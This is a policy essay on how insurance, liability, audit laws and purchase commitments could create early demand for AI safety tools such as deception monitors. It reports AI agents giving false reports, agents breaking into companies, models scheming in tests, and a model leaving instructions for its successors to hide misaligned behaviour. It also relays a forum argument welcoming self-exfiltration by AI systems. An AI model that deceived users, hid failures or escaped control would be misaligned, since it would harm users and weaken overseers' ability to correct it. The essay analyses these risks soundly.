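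Many vendors now offer to control which accounts a retailer's agents can open and which files the agents can send. Those controls would not have stopped the fake return label in *AgentDecept*, because the agent that sent it had permission to use the account and send the email.

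## How insurance, law and purchase commitments create demand early

By late 2026, few companies had bought software to detect deception by their own AI agents, because few knew of any loss from it. Courts, insurers and governments can get companies to buy such tools sooner by making a risk cost them money before it causes harm. A buyer can also promise to purchase a tool that doesn't exist yet, which gives a vendor a reason to start work before ordinary customers appear.

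| | What comes before the harm | What can stop it working |
|---|---|---|
| Liability law | The prospect of paying damages | Managers doubt the danger, victims cannot trace it, or the company could not pay |
| Insurance | A premium, and conditions for getting cover | Companies go without cover, or insurers exclude the risk or cannot judge it |
| Audit law | A deadline and a penalty | The government postpones it, does not enforce it, or accepts a company's own tests |
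| Advance purchase commitment | A promised sale | Nobody can write a good enough standard for the product |

In the earlier example, an AI system has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $500 million loss, and a tool halves that chance for $1 million a year. If courts would make the company pay for the whole loss, the tool is worth $2.5 million a year to managers who believe the 1 per cent figure, but nothing to managers who think the accident impossible. If the company must also carry insurance that costs 1.4 times the average yearly loss, the premium is $7 million a year without the tool and $3.5 million with it. The tool then saves $3.5 million a year whatever the managers believe, because the premium depends on the insurer's estimate of the danger.

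This works only if the insurer knows that the tool halves the risk. Something also has to make the company buy insurance, since managers who think an accident is impossible won't choose to pay $7 million to cover it.

### Where liability stops

An insurer charges for the damages a policyholder might owe, so the premium leaves out harm that no court would make the policyholder pay for. Comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025) raise this objection to the idea that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the cost of the harm they do.

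AI agents make it harder to assign liability. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates further agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, the user gave a lawful instruction, and the developer can argue that it sold a general-purpose tool. If users and developers don't expect to pay damages, they have no reason to buy a monitor that would catch the copying.

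Liability also adds no further deterrence once the damages are large enough to bankrupt the company. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, to address this. Suppose an AI system does $2 million of damage in an accident that had a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a $100 billion disaster. A court could add $100 million for the disaster the company had risked. Companies that expected such rulings would have a strong reason to prevent small accidents, but judges and juries would have to estimate the chance of disaster with very little evidence.

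Liability gives developers little incentive to fund safety research that rivals can copy. A developer that has to pay for its own accidents still gets nothing for the accidents its published research prevents elsewhere. An essay from the Institute for Law & AI accepts this limit, though it argues that liability should be the centrepiece of AI policy.

### When insurance makes companies safer

Insurance can make companies more careless because someone else will pay for their accidents, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers do enough good to outweigh this problem.

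He begins with the reasons uninsured companies take too little care, since insurers could correct these. Among developers of the most advanced AI, he finds a race for market share, safety research that also benefits rivals, overconfident founders, and the risk that one company's accident will turn the public against them all. He thinks these matter more than companies being unable to pay for all the harm they cause. Microsoft or Alphabet could survive a $20 billion claim, which is about the most that commercial insurers could cover, although smaller developers might not. He sees less room for insurers to reduce mistakes that hurt a product's own customers, since customers already punish those.

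Whether insurers reduce harm depends on the risk, the policyholder, the insurer and the market. Insurers work hardest to prevent losses large enough to threaten them. In studies that Trout cites, insurance seems to have reduced oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies more careless. Large corporate customers get safety audits and advice from engineers, while small ones get a standard policy and little attention.

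Specialist insurers are better than general ones at making customers safer, and so are mutuals, which belong to their policyholders. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. It also has a monopoly on some of the cover it sells. In a competitive market, an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival with lower prices.

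Insurers can also cut their losses by hiring lawyers instead of safety engineers. Trout therefore favours strict liability, which gives lawyers less to argue about because victims don't have to prove negligence. But in an abstract on LexBlog, Mark Geistfeld points out that injured people often have health insurance already. If companies must insure the same injuries under strict liability, two policies cover one loss, and customers pay for the second through higher prices.

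Trout is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which would gain if governments relied more on insurance. He says he finished the research before joining and that AIUC did not fund it. He was already consulting for the company when he wrote *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* with two of its founders.

### Why cover for catastrophes needs a push

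Trout doesn't expect useful insurance against AI catastrophes to develop on its own. Existing policies almost always exclude war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers usually enter a new market by selling small policies and using the claims to work out what to charge, but they can't do that for a disaster that might ruin them the first time it happens.

Based on conversations with insurers, he expects that a few would sell a developer perhaps a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at 6 to 10 per cent of the limit each year. A $300 million policy would then cost $18 million to $30 million a year, compared with $150,000 to $1.5 million at typical rates for cyber insurance. He thinks nobody would sell cover much above $500 million.

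Demand for insurance is weak too, because every developer would benefit from an insurer that policed the whole industry, but each would rather its rivals paid for it. The largest companies can also insure themselves through a *captive*, a subsidiary that covers only its parent and has little power to change how the parent behaves.

Trout thinks that whether a government insurance requirement helped would depend on its design. He would require only the few most advanced developers to carry insurance, each with about $2 billion or more of cover for named catastrophes. The policies could not exclude biological weapons or infrastructure failure, and developers could not use captives (insurers they own) to meet the requirement. If many companies instead had to carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI harm, he expects insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes and wait for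 claims.

Since no insurer sells such a policy, the developers would have to form a mutual insurer. If they didn't, the government could make insurers share the risk through a joint company. Either body would have a few large customers and could lose a great deal, so it would have good reason to require testing and monitoring before the first disaster. This is the most direct way for companies that sell those services to find paying customers before the harm is visible.

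No government has tried this with AI, and the best precedent is nuclear power. Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that by the 1970s insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated one per 20,000 years. Insurers can therefore sometimes judge a rare danger well with little data. But a $2 billion policy would leave most of a $100 billion disaster uninsured, and no policy could pay out after human extinction. Trout argues that precautions against the lesser catastrophes would probably also make the worst ones less likely.

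### The record of cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance law and cybersecurity policy, expect AI insurers to repeat the failures of cyber insurers. In 2012, American officials hoped that cyber insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and offer discounts to companies that took them. According to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), insurers helped companies cover the costs of attacks but did little to prevent them.

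Companies did not have to report most cyberattacks, so insurers had poor data. They judged a customer's security mainly by questionnaire. A company could truthfully answer that it required a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, without mentioning old accounts where nobody had switched it on. Insurers that asked for deeper checks risked losing business to those that did not. Most therefore set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid about the same as before. In 2019 and 2020, an unexpected surge in ransomware claims led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums.

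Insurers also supplied lawyers who sometimes kept investigation findings off the record to keep plaintiffs from using them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect all these problems to be at least as bad for most AI risks, because the technology changes quickly and experts disagree about which safeguards work. They want governments to require incident reports, tests and audits directly.

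Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on requiring a few controls, including the second login step. AI insurers can also run simulated attacks on a live system cheaply, which nobody could do with a reactor. He argues that even a crude premium based on a company's size makes large-scale AI use expensive and so restrains the riskiest growth.

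A crude premium based only on how much AI a customer uses does little for companies that sell safety tools, because the customer can lower it by running fewer agents but not by monitoring them. Insurers create demand for monitoring tools only when they reward or require monitoring, and cyber insurers took about two decades to agree on a short list of controls.

Both sides may be right about different parts of the AI market. Insurers will probably send questionnaires to the thousands of companies that deploy agents, while they could inspect the few developers of advanced models as they do nuclear plants. But reactors changed slowly, and a federal regulator could shut them down, so insurers deserve only part of the credit for their safety record.

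### What insurers sold in 2026

In 2026, most insurance for AI losses was accidental. Older policies neither mentioned nor excluded AI, so a customer might be able to claim for an AI mistake the insurer had never thought about. More than 90 per cent of insured AI risk is *silent* in this way, according to figures from the broker Aon in *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. An insurer that hasn't noticed it covers AI agents can't charge more for dangerous ones or ask for a monitor. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

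Insurers have begun seeking the option to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the American market, published optional exclusions in January. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for these policies in 49 states by the middle of the year. Insurers may not use the exclusions they file. AIG, for example, told the Illinois regulator that it had no immediate plans to apply its own, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*.

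Cyber insurers responded more mildly after agents broke into outside companies in the summer. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reported that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policies, and that insurers were mostly clarifying the wording. If a company gives an agent access to its network to fix security flaws, and the agent uses one of them to expose private data, a traditional policy might not cover the loss because there was no hacker and perhaps no unauthorised access.

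Other insurers now sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Munich Re insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million. HSB, the former boiler insurer that Munich Re now owns, launched an AI liability policy for small businesses in March. National Law Review reports that Cowbell plans to sell one from 1 January 2027 to small and medium-sized American firms that use agents. The policy is meant to cover agents that exceed their authority, act without a required approval, leak data or produce inaccurate output. If inaccurate output includes the false report about a return label, Cowbell would have a reason to ask whether a retailer checks its agents' reports.

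*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found that insurers were sorting AI risks by type, with some offering to cover fabricated answers, others deepfake fraud, and others models that become less accurate over time. The study relied mainly on insurers' public statements, so an insurer might still refuse a claim for a threat that its product appears to cover.

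None of these policies is large enough for the biggest developers. The chief executive of Testudo, an AI insurer, said that developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has a commercial interest in saying so, but Anthropic gave investors a similar warning. In its share sale documents, it said the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that insurance did not fully cover Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

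Insurers worry more about thousands of claims at once than about one very large claim. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, it will pay about $10 million in a typical year and very rarely more than $20 million. If all 1,000 customers use the same AI model and the same fault would affect them all, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind over 80 per cent of business use.

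Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer businesses billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if they shared incident data, agreed on standards and used safety tests to set prices. Trout and colleagues also propose a mutual insurer for AI developers and government support to cover the largest catastrophes.

### Whether exclusions make companies safer

A company that loses its AI insurance has to pay for its own AI losses, which should make it more careful. In *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, Riedenstein (2025) expects this to push companies towards safety standards that researchers have long recommended without much success. She notes that advisers were already telling companies to prepare by keeping a list of their AI systems and commissioning independent tests.

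The purchase rule partly supports her. Suppose a company faces a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $20 million loss from its AI agents, and its insurer would pay all but the first $1 million. A monitor that halves the chance is worth $5,000 a year to the company, or $100,000 a year if the insurer excludes AI losses.

But the company has to know it has lost the cover. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, says most companies don't. Insurers often add the exclusion in the small print of a renewal. A company with only $5 million to lose would also value the monitor at just $25,000, and its victims would go unpaid.

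An insurer that covered the risk would save an average of $95,000 a year if the customer used the monitor. It could require a monitor as a condition of cover, and unlike the customer, it might have seen agents fail at other companies. QBE already does something similar by covering fines under the European Union's AI Act only for companies that can show they comply with the law's governance rules. Insurers of AI models also often run simulations before setting a price, which serve as a kind of audit. A policy without conditions therefore creates the least demand. An exclusion creates demand among companies that understand their own risk, and a policy with conditions can also reach companies that don't.

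But insurance conditions can backfire. The investor David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that an insurer could sometimes refuse to cover a company's directors if someone at the company had reported a safety problem internally. This might scare directors into fixing problems, but it might equally lead them to discourage written reports.

### Laws that set a date

Lawmakers can require safety work by a set date, before a disaster happens, but recent AI laws often let companies comply without buying anything from a safety firm. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. From August 2025, developers of the most powerful new general-purpose models have had to test them, including with simulated attacks, and report serious incidents. They may run the tests themselves. Companies that sign the voluntary code accompanying the law also agree to use outside evaluators,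 with some exceptions.

The EU will require companies that supply AI for sensitive uses such as hiring to manage its risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight. Most can check their own compliance, though some uses require a check by an outside body. These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 for many uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A vendor that built compliance software for the original date must wait at least 16 months longer for customers, much as General Motors had to wait for demand for its airbags.

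California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. It caps the penalty at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people, so fines alone won't persuade a large developer to buy much. Two other California bills from 2025 would have affected the supply of audits more than the demand. SB 813 would have had private bodies certify AI models and given developers who volunteered some protection in court. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct, but it would not have required anyone to hire them.

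The European and Californian laws both came before the break-in at Hugging Face, so governments can act on AI before a well-known accident. But a legal obligation to buy is not always enough to create demand. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use software to screen job applicants to get an independent audit for bias. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) found published audits from only 18 of 391 employers. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software falls under it.

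### A promise to buy

Advance purchase commitments influence sellers, unlike liability, insurance and audit laws, which influence the company that could do the harm. The best-known commitment was for a pneumococcal vaccine. In the 2000s, pneumococcal disease killed more than 700,000 young children a year, mostly in poor countries. American children had been getting a vaccine since 2000, but it cost over $50 a dose and didn't cover some of the strains common in Africa and Asia. Drug companies had little reason to build factories for customers who could not pay.

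In 2007, Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to companies that would supply a suitable vaccine. The target was 200 million doses a year, and a company that agreed to supply part of that for ten years could claim the same proportion of the money. In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each agreed to supply 30 million doses a year, or 15 per cent of the target, so each qualified for $225 million.

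The companies received $7 for each early dose, half of it from the $1.5 billion, until their share of that money ran out after about 64 million doses. They could charge at most $3.50 each for the rest of the 300 million doses. The high early price helped pay for factories, and the cap kept the vaccine affordable afterwards.

The economists Kremer, Levin and Snyder report in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) that the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives, though they can't say how many of those children would have got a vaccine anyway. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the rest of the world almost five years faster than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, complained that donors had overpaid two rich companies for vaccines the companies were already developing.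 Both vaccines were at a late stage of development by 2007, so the commitment paid mainly for factories and supply. This makes it weaker evidence that a commitment can bring about a new invention.

Pneumococcal disease was also a visible harm without buyers who could pay. Project BioShield, for which the US Congress set aside $5.6 billion in 2004 to buy drugs and vaccines against biological attack, is a closer parallel for a latent harm. The government promised VaxGen, a small company, $877.5 million for an anthrax vaccine, but cancelled the contract two years later when the company missed a deadline. In 2007 the government ordered 20 million doses of a new smallpox vaccine from Bavarian Nordic, although smallpox no longer existed outside laboratories. The vaccine turned out to protect against mpox, a related disease, but by the time mpox spread in 2022 most of the doses had expired, and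 clinics ran short. A purchase commitment can therefore get a tool built before anyone needs it, but keeping the tool ready requires continued funding.

### Whether anyone could write the standard for AI

One advantage of a purchase commitment for AI safety over a research grant is that the funder would pay nothing if nobody succeeded, so the seller would carry the risk. If a tool costs $10 million to develop and has a one in four chance of meeting the standard, the promised profit before development costs has to exceed $40 million for the work to be worth starting. A start-up would also need investors who trusted the promise, since it would have to spend the $10 million first.

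Both sides of a purchase commitment would need to know exactly what counts as success. The pneumococcal vaccine had to cover strains that caused at least 60 per cent of severe disease in its target region, including three named strains. The World Health Organization could check this, and it knew from earlier trials what immune response to look for.

Some AI safety tools could have a standard of this kind. A funder could promise to pay for a detector that caught 90 per cent of the runs with outright false claims and raised false alarms on only 0.1 per cent of innocent turns. Zhang and colleagues' probe caught 57 per cent of such runs. At 16 turns a run, the new detector would flag fewer than one honest run in 50. Judges could check for false claims by comparing each agent's report with the log of what it did.

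A vendor would then have an incentive to build a detector that passes the test, whether or not it works elsewhere. The judges could keep the test cases secret and run the detector in real offices as well as staged ones. But they have no proven way to tell whether a detector that catches today's models lying about errands would catch a more capable model that was hiding something important. Nobody could specify "prevents an AI system from escaping human control" so that a judge could check it beforehand.

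A funder could partly solve this by spreading the payments over several years and testing the detector on each new generation of models. The vendor would then have to keep improving it to keep getting paid. But nobody knows how hard future models will be to read, so investors would value the promised payments less, and the funder would have to offer more money to get anyone to start.

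## The case for building before customers ask, and the objections to it

Without a binding promise from a buyer, a vendor that starts early is betting its own or its investors' money that customers will come. Several founders and investors have argued that more people should make this bet. Their case rests on four premises:

- Society has to prevent some harms the first time, because it could not recover from them.
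- Safety tools have a long *lead time*, which is the time from starting work on a tool to having it in working use.
- Most customers will not pay until they have suffered a loss or seen one.
- Early work *transfers*, meaning that a tool made for today's AI problems also works, at least partly, on later and more dangerous ones.

The case also assumes that nobody else would have the tool ready in time, because otherwise starting early gains nothing. The histories of boilers and seat belts support the claim that most customers pay only after harm is visible, although companies paid for year 2000 repairs before anything failed. There is much less evidence that tools built for today's AI systems will work on more dangerous ones, because those do not exist yet.

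Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, bases his case mainly on future demand. In *AI safety as a YC startup*, he points out that some AI problems, such as misinformation, already exist, but current models cannot kill everyone. He expects the market to grow a lot and thinks venture capital exists for such long-term bets. He wants to act as if AI will match human abilities within five years, though he admits he may believe this partly because he wants to be someone who believes it.

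Hobbhahn thinks AI safety is closer to a market that somebody has to create than to one that is bound to appear. He argues that a company could create it now, but that it would take years to form by itself. Purely profit-driven firms might build safety products eventually, but he considers that too late for risks that people must prevent before experiencing them. Such firms would also struggle to make good tools, because most people who understand these risks work for non-profits or AI developers.

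Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes argue in BlueDot Impact's essay on safety start-ups that governments can require a safeguard once companies can buy it. Seat belts fit this pattern. But Congress didn't require airbags until 1991, although General Motors had first sold them in its 1974 models, so having a product on the market doesn't make a law likely.

These advocates have a stake in the idea. Petersson and Hobbhahn run companies of the kind they recommend, Mawby is building one, and BlueDot Impact helps people start them.

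They also expect a large market. Eric, who co-founded the recruiting company RippleMatch and left because he was worried about catastrophic risk from AI, guesses in *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* that companies will spend a mid to high single-digit percentage of their AI budgets on risk and compliance. Hobbhahn compares AI safety to IT security, which he puts at 5 to 10 per cent of the IT market, but says AI safety's share could be much lower if AI turns out to be easy to control. Spending is still far below that level. Gartner expects companies to spend $2.8 billion on securing AI in 2026, which is 5 per cent of $56 billion, and companies spend many times that on AI.

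### What an early start is worth

Suppose a tool takes 18 months to build from nothing. A vendor builds an early version now for $10 million. If the threat later appears in the form the vendor expected, adapting the tool takes six months, so customers get it 12 months sooner than if work had started when they asked. The threat does $20 million of harm a month, and the tool would prevent 40 per cent of it. The vendor sees a 30 per cent chance that the threat takes the expected form and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance that nobody else has a tool ready in time. The value of starting early is

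chance the threat takes the expected form × chance nobody else builds the tool in time × months gained × monthly harm × share prevented

or

0.3 × 0.5 × 12 × $20 million × 0.4 = $14.4 million

The early start is therefore worth more than it costs, but small changes to the estimates can reverse the answer.

| Estimates | Value | Worth $10m? |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $14.4m | Yes |
| Chance that nobody else builds it is 20%, not 50% | $5.8m | No |
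| Adapting the tool takes 12 months, so the early start gains only 6 | $7.2m | No |
| Harm is $2bn a month, but the chance of the expected form is 0.3% | $14.4m | Yes |

With the other estimates unchanged, the project is worth its cost only if the chance that nobody else builds the tool is above about 35 per cent, or if starting early gains more than about eight months.

A vendor's chance of predicting a threat correctly and its chance of having few rivals also tend to move in opposite directions. If every expert expects a threat, it is more likely to appear in the expected form, but other vendors are also more likely to prepare for it. A vendor that prepares for a threat nobody else has thought of will have few rivals but a good chance of being wrong.

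The calculation is less reliable for very large harms, and an advocate could use it to justify almost any project by imagining a big enough disaster. Nobody can tell whether the chance of a particular AI catastrophe is 0.3 per cent or 0.03 per cent, but the tool in the last row is worth only $1.4 million at the lower figure.

Even if the tool is worth $14.4 million, the vendor may earn nothing, because the benefit goes to the people who would have been harmed. Suppose customers bear a quarter of the harm. If the threat appears as expected and nobody else has a tool, the tool saves them $24 million. The vendor might charge them half of that, or $12 million, but the chance of this is only 15 per cent, so its expected revenue is $1.8 million. After the tool's $10 million cost, society gains $4.4 million on average, while the vendor loses $8.2 million. Waiting makes this worse, because an investor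 who wants a return of 25 per cent a year and has to wait three years needs $19.5 million back, which is more than the tool is worth to everyone combined.

A firm can also gain far more from building a safety tool than the public does. If five firms are racing to build the same tool, the one that finishes a month before the others might win most of the customers, although the public gets only one extra month of protection. Investors therefore have much more reason to fund tools that someone would have built anyway than tools that nobody else will build.

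### Whether the tool will fit the danger

A vendor that builds early may prepare for the wrong threat. The Houston team, for example, had to redesign its SARS vaccine when a different coronavirus arrived. Hobbhahn accepts that his whole case depends on enough of the work carrying over. Otherwise, he says, turning it into a product distracts from safety more than it helps.

He expects AI that can do months of safety research by itself to come from a version of today's methods. It would use *transformers*, the type of network behind current language models, with large-scale training on data and then on increasingly long tasks. He expects breakthroughs in memory and continual learning, but thinks they would leave the basic approach in place. If he is right, several kinds of tool should stay useful:

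- Software for generating, running and analysing tests does not depend much on how a model works inside.
- Monitors can read an agent's code and its messages to other software, which he expects to remain readable even if the model's private reasoning does not.
- Some methods for examining a model's internal workings carry over, at least partly, to other designs.
- Computer security depends more on what a system can reach than on its design.

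He says his case should not convince readers who think safety needs a theoretical breakthrough, and he is less sure that it holds for systems far beyond human ability.

So far, the software for running tests seems to last longer than the tests. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of its assessments of new models, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored nearly perfectly on tasks that measured whether it could sabotage AI research, and did better than the human comparison group. A test that a model has nearly mastered can show little about a more capable successor, so evaluators need harder tasks, but they could run them with much of the same software. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* also includes a warning that, without deeper access to models, outside evaluators may soon struggle to make rigorous claims about loss of control.

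One case is encouraging for building early. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* described tests the company had built with Apollo Research, in which several advanced models behaved in ways consistent with scheming. These were controlled tests, and no customer had lost money from such behaviour. OpenAI later found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions telling future versions of itself to hide mistakes and misaligned behaviour from users. The early work had therefore prepared people to study a problem that later appeared in a much newer model. This is better evidence that expertise carries over to newer models than that any particular tool does. It also covers only about a year, and the argument for building ahead depends on tools working on AI systems that could cause a catastrophe.

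### When customers pull the firm elsewhere

A firm that survives until the threat appears may have moved on to other work by then. Hobbhahn calls this "getting pulled sideways" and describes three ways it could happen. A firm that sells safety tests to AI developers might find that developers pay more for tests of ability, or for simulated tasks on which to train their models. A firm that builds safety monitors might earn more by using them to measure what models can do. A firm with too few developers to support it might build products for ordinary companies, with no clear idea of how those products would help with more dangerous AI.

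Before it became a company itself, Apollo Research described the danger in a comment on Eric's post. It gave the example of an organisation that sets out to test the most advanced models, because they are the most likely to be risky, but finds that many more customers want tests for weaker ones. Each step away from the original purpose is easy to excuse as necessary for growth, and hard to undo because by then some investors have joined for the product and some staff only want to ship it.

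Advocates reply that founders who care about the danger can resist. In *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, Apart, which runs AI safety research programmes, advises them to take investment late, so that they keep control, and to avoid growing quickly until they have proven demand and a business model that rewards safety. It suggests $1 million in annual recurring revenue as a sign of proven demand. But a firm that must wait years for customers may not reach that revenue without investors, so the advice suits firms with something to sell now better than firms building ahead of demand.

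Several advocates also recommend incorporating as a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. This gives directors a defence if they turn down profitable work that would harm the purpose, but it does little to stop directors who want to take that work. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, and they compete to build more capable models.

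Hobbhahn admits that he personally worries about motivated reasoning. A founder can say that work on capabilities will fund more safety research later, or that ordinary monitoring teaches the team how to catch rarer failures, and either could be true. Donors and customers could judge a firm better by its actions than by its founders' intentions, for example by how many of its staff work on failures that no customer has asked about.

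### Whether developers would have done the work anyway

Some early work may replace safety spending by AI developers instead of adding to it. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the idea that developers have commercial reasons to make models safe, because accidents hurt their brand and invite lawsuits and regulation. A developer will therefore spend on safety until another dollar there earns no more than another dollar spent on making its models more capable. An outsider who provides the same safety work has roughly no effect, because the developer would have paid for it anyway.

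Suppose a developer plans to spend $10 million on monitoring, and a charity gives it a tool that does $4 million worth of that work. The developer can now spend $6 million on monitoring and the other $4 million on capabilities, and its models are no safer than they would have been. If the developer buys the tool from a company for $4 million instead, it has no extra money to spend. The objection is therefore strongest against free tools that developers want, which are the tools a philanthropic funder might be proudest to support.

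Such critics often point out that the safety field's own figures understate what AI developers already do. Apart contrasts $67 billion a year of investment in AI with $250 million for AI safety. When a reader replied that much of the $67 billion must go to reliability, security and monitoring, the author agreed.

But developers do not always have the tool when they need it. OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire after the security breaches of summer 2026 suggests its own interpretability tools were not enough. Anthropic has had a large interpretability team for years, so without Goodfire it would probably do more of the same work itself than OpenAI would. An outside firm can also serve the thousands of companies that use AI models but could not build such tools themselves.

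The post also allows for exceptions. Developers are less likely to do work aimed specifically at preventing human extinction, because it is less useful to their business. People who care about extinction may also do a better job than people who only need a model to look safe. In the example above, these factors are all included in the chance that nobody else builds the tool in time. A founder can estimate that chance by considering what developers are likely to finish within the next year.

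### Fewer small incidents, less public pressure

The same post makes the more unsettling objection that donor-funded safety work raises total safety effort only until others cut back. Warning signs make companies, governments and the public more aware of a risk, so they put more effort into safety. Safety work, including work a donor funds, leads to fewer warning signs, so their awareness falls and they put in less effort. Effort can also settle at too low a level, because people respond to the failures they see, and an AI system that is good at hiding its failures will not alarm them.

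If this is right, a tool that prevents small incidents could make a catastrophe more likely by removing the pressure for strong laws or an international treaty. The post's recommendations depend on how capable AI has become:

- While AI systems could not take over even without any controls, developers should mostly leave control tools switched off, so that failures stay visible.
- Once systems could take over without controls, developers should have the controls running.
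- Once controls are no longer enough, only systems with trustworthy goals are safe.

According to the post, it would be welcome if AI systems copied themselves out of a developer's computers and hacked data centres, provided that people eventually contained them.

The objection has some historical support. Bartrip concluded that private boiler inspection almost certainly delayed regulation in Britain, and Ronan thought that Ford's retreat from selling safety may have helped bring about the American car safety law. But accidents don't reliably produce good laws or lasting demand. Congress responded to the *Moselle* explosion with a steamboat law that had no measurable effect, and demand for flood insurance usually fades within years of a flood. Relying on accidents also means that people are hurt without their consent.

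A bigger problem is that nobody knows when AI will become capable enough to make the controls essential. The post says this could be soon, and that its author does not know how long control tools take to deploy. A developer that waited for proof that it needed controls might get them running too late, which is the reason for building ahead. Doing control research now and keeping it secret, as the post suggests, would avoid part of the delay, but the developer would still have to test the tools on its own systems.

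Monitoring can also produce warning signs. METR could list 44 incidents only because someone had noticed them. A monitor that stops an agent from deleting a database also leaves a record of the attempt, which could worry legislators if they saw it. Companies usually keep such records private, so a law requiring them to report serious attempts would keep the warnings visible while monitoring reduced the losses.

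### Revenue or foresight

Many people in start-ups would reject working back from a distant danger. In the discussion of Hobbhahn's post, one reader argued that successful founders usually change direction at least once, and that safety founders fail by trying to build the perfect product from the start. The reader thought they should build whatever sells, then use the money and the larger team to make a second product aimed at more dangerous AI. Mawby and Landes add that a grant-funded researcher can work on the wrong problem for years as long as funders are persuaded, whereas a company with no sales soon learns that something is wrong.

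Hobbhahn partly agrees. He compares AI safety to solar power, which at first needed discoveries that universities were best placed to make, and later needed factories and customers. He thinks that in some areas of AI safety, people now learn at least as much from the market as from research.

But sales show only what customers want now. If a retailer has never noticed its agents deceiving anyone, its refusal to buy a deception monitor is weak evidence of how often they do. Petersson concedes that it is very hard to know whether you have made something people want when the problem is still in the future. A vendor can learn from customers how to install a monitor quickly, what to charge and how many false alarms staff will tolerate, but not which catastrophe to prepare for.

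The plan to make a second product later can work. Alice spent nearly a decade tracking fraud, extremism and other abuse on large online platforms, then used what it learned to test and protect AI models (Alice, 2026). In August 2026, it said it was approaching $100 million in annual recurring revenue and worked with eight of the ten leading AI developers. Its AI business had grown by more than 500 per cent in two years, though the company did not say how much of its revenue came from that business. Alice's knowledge of how people abuse technology was useful against people attacking AI models, but it may help less with a model that causes trouble by itself. A founder who expects dangerous AI within five years also doesn't have ten years to work on a first product.

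### How firms pay for the wait

Some firms sell to the few customers who already care, who in Petersson's case are mostly researchers. He advises founders in this position to charge more, since their customers often have no competitor to turn to. Even modest sales reduce the funding a firm needs. A firm that spends $4 million a year needs $12 million to last three years, but only $7.5 million if it sells $1.5 million of tests a year.

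Others apply the same method to a present problem. Eric expected many start-ups to begin with short-term safety concerns and move on to long-term ones. Apollo Research earns money from a monitor that stops coding agents from leaking or deleting data. Hobbhahn hopes the lessons from frequent failures like these will help the company catch scheming, which is much rarer. He considers monitoring the most promising area for this, but says nobody has yet verified it in practice.

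Grants can pay for work that has no customer. In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million for research on keeping AI systems predictable and under human control. The fund's backers included British and Canadian public bodies, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several philanthropic funders, according to DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025). The fund is small by venture capital standards. Goodfire alone raised roughly seven times as much in its February 2026 round.

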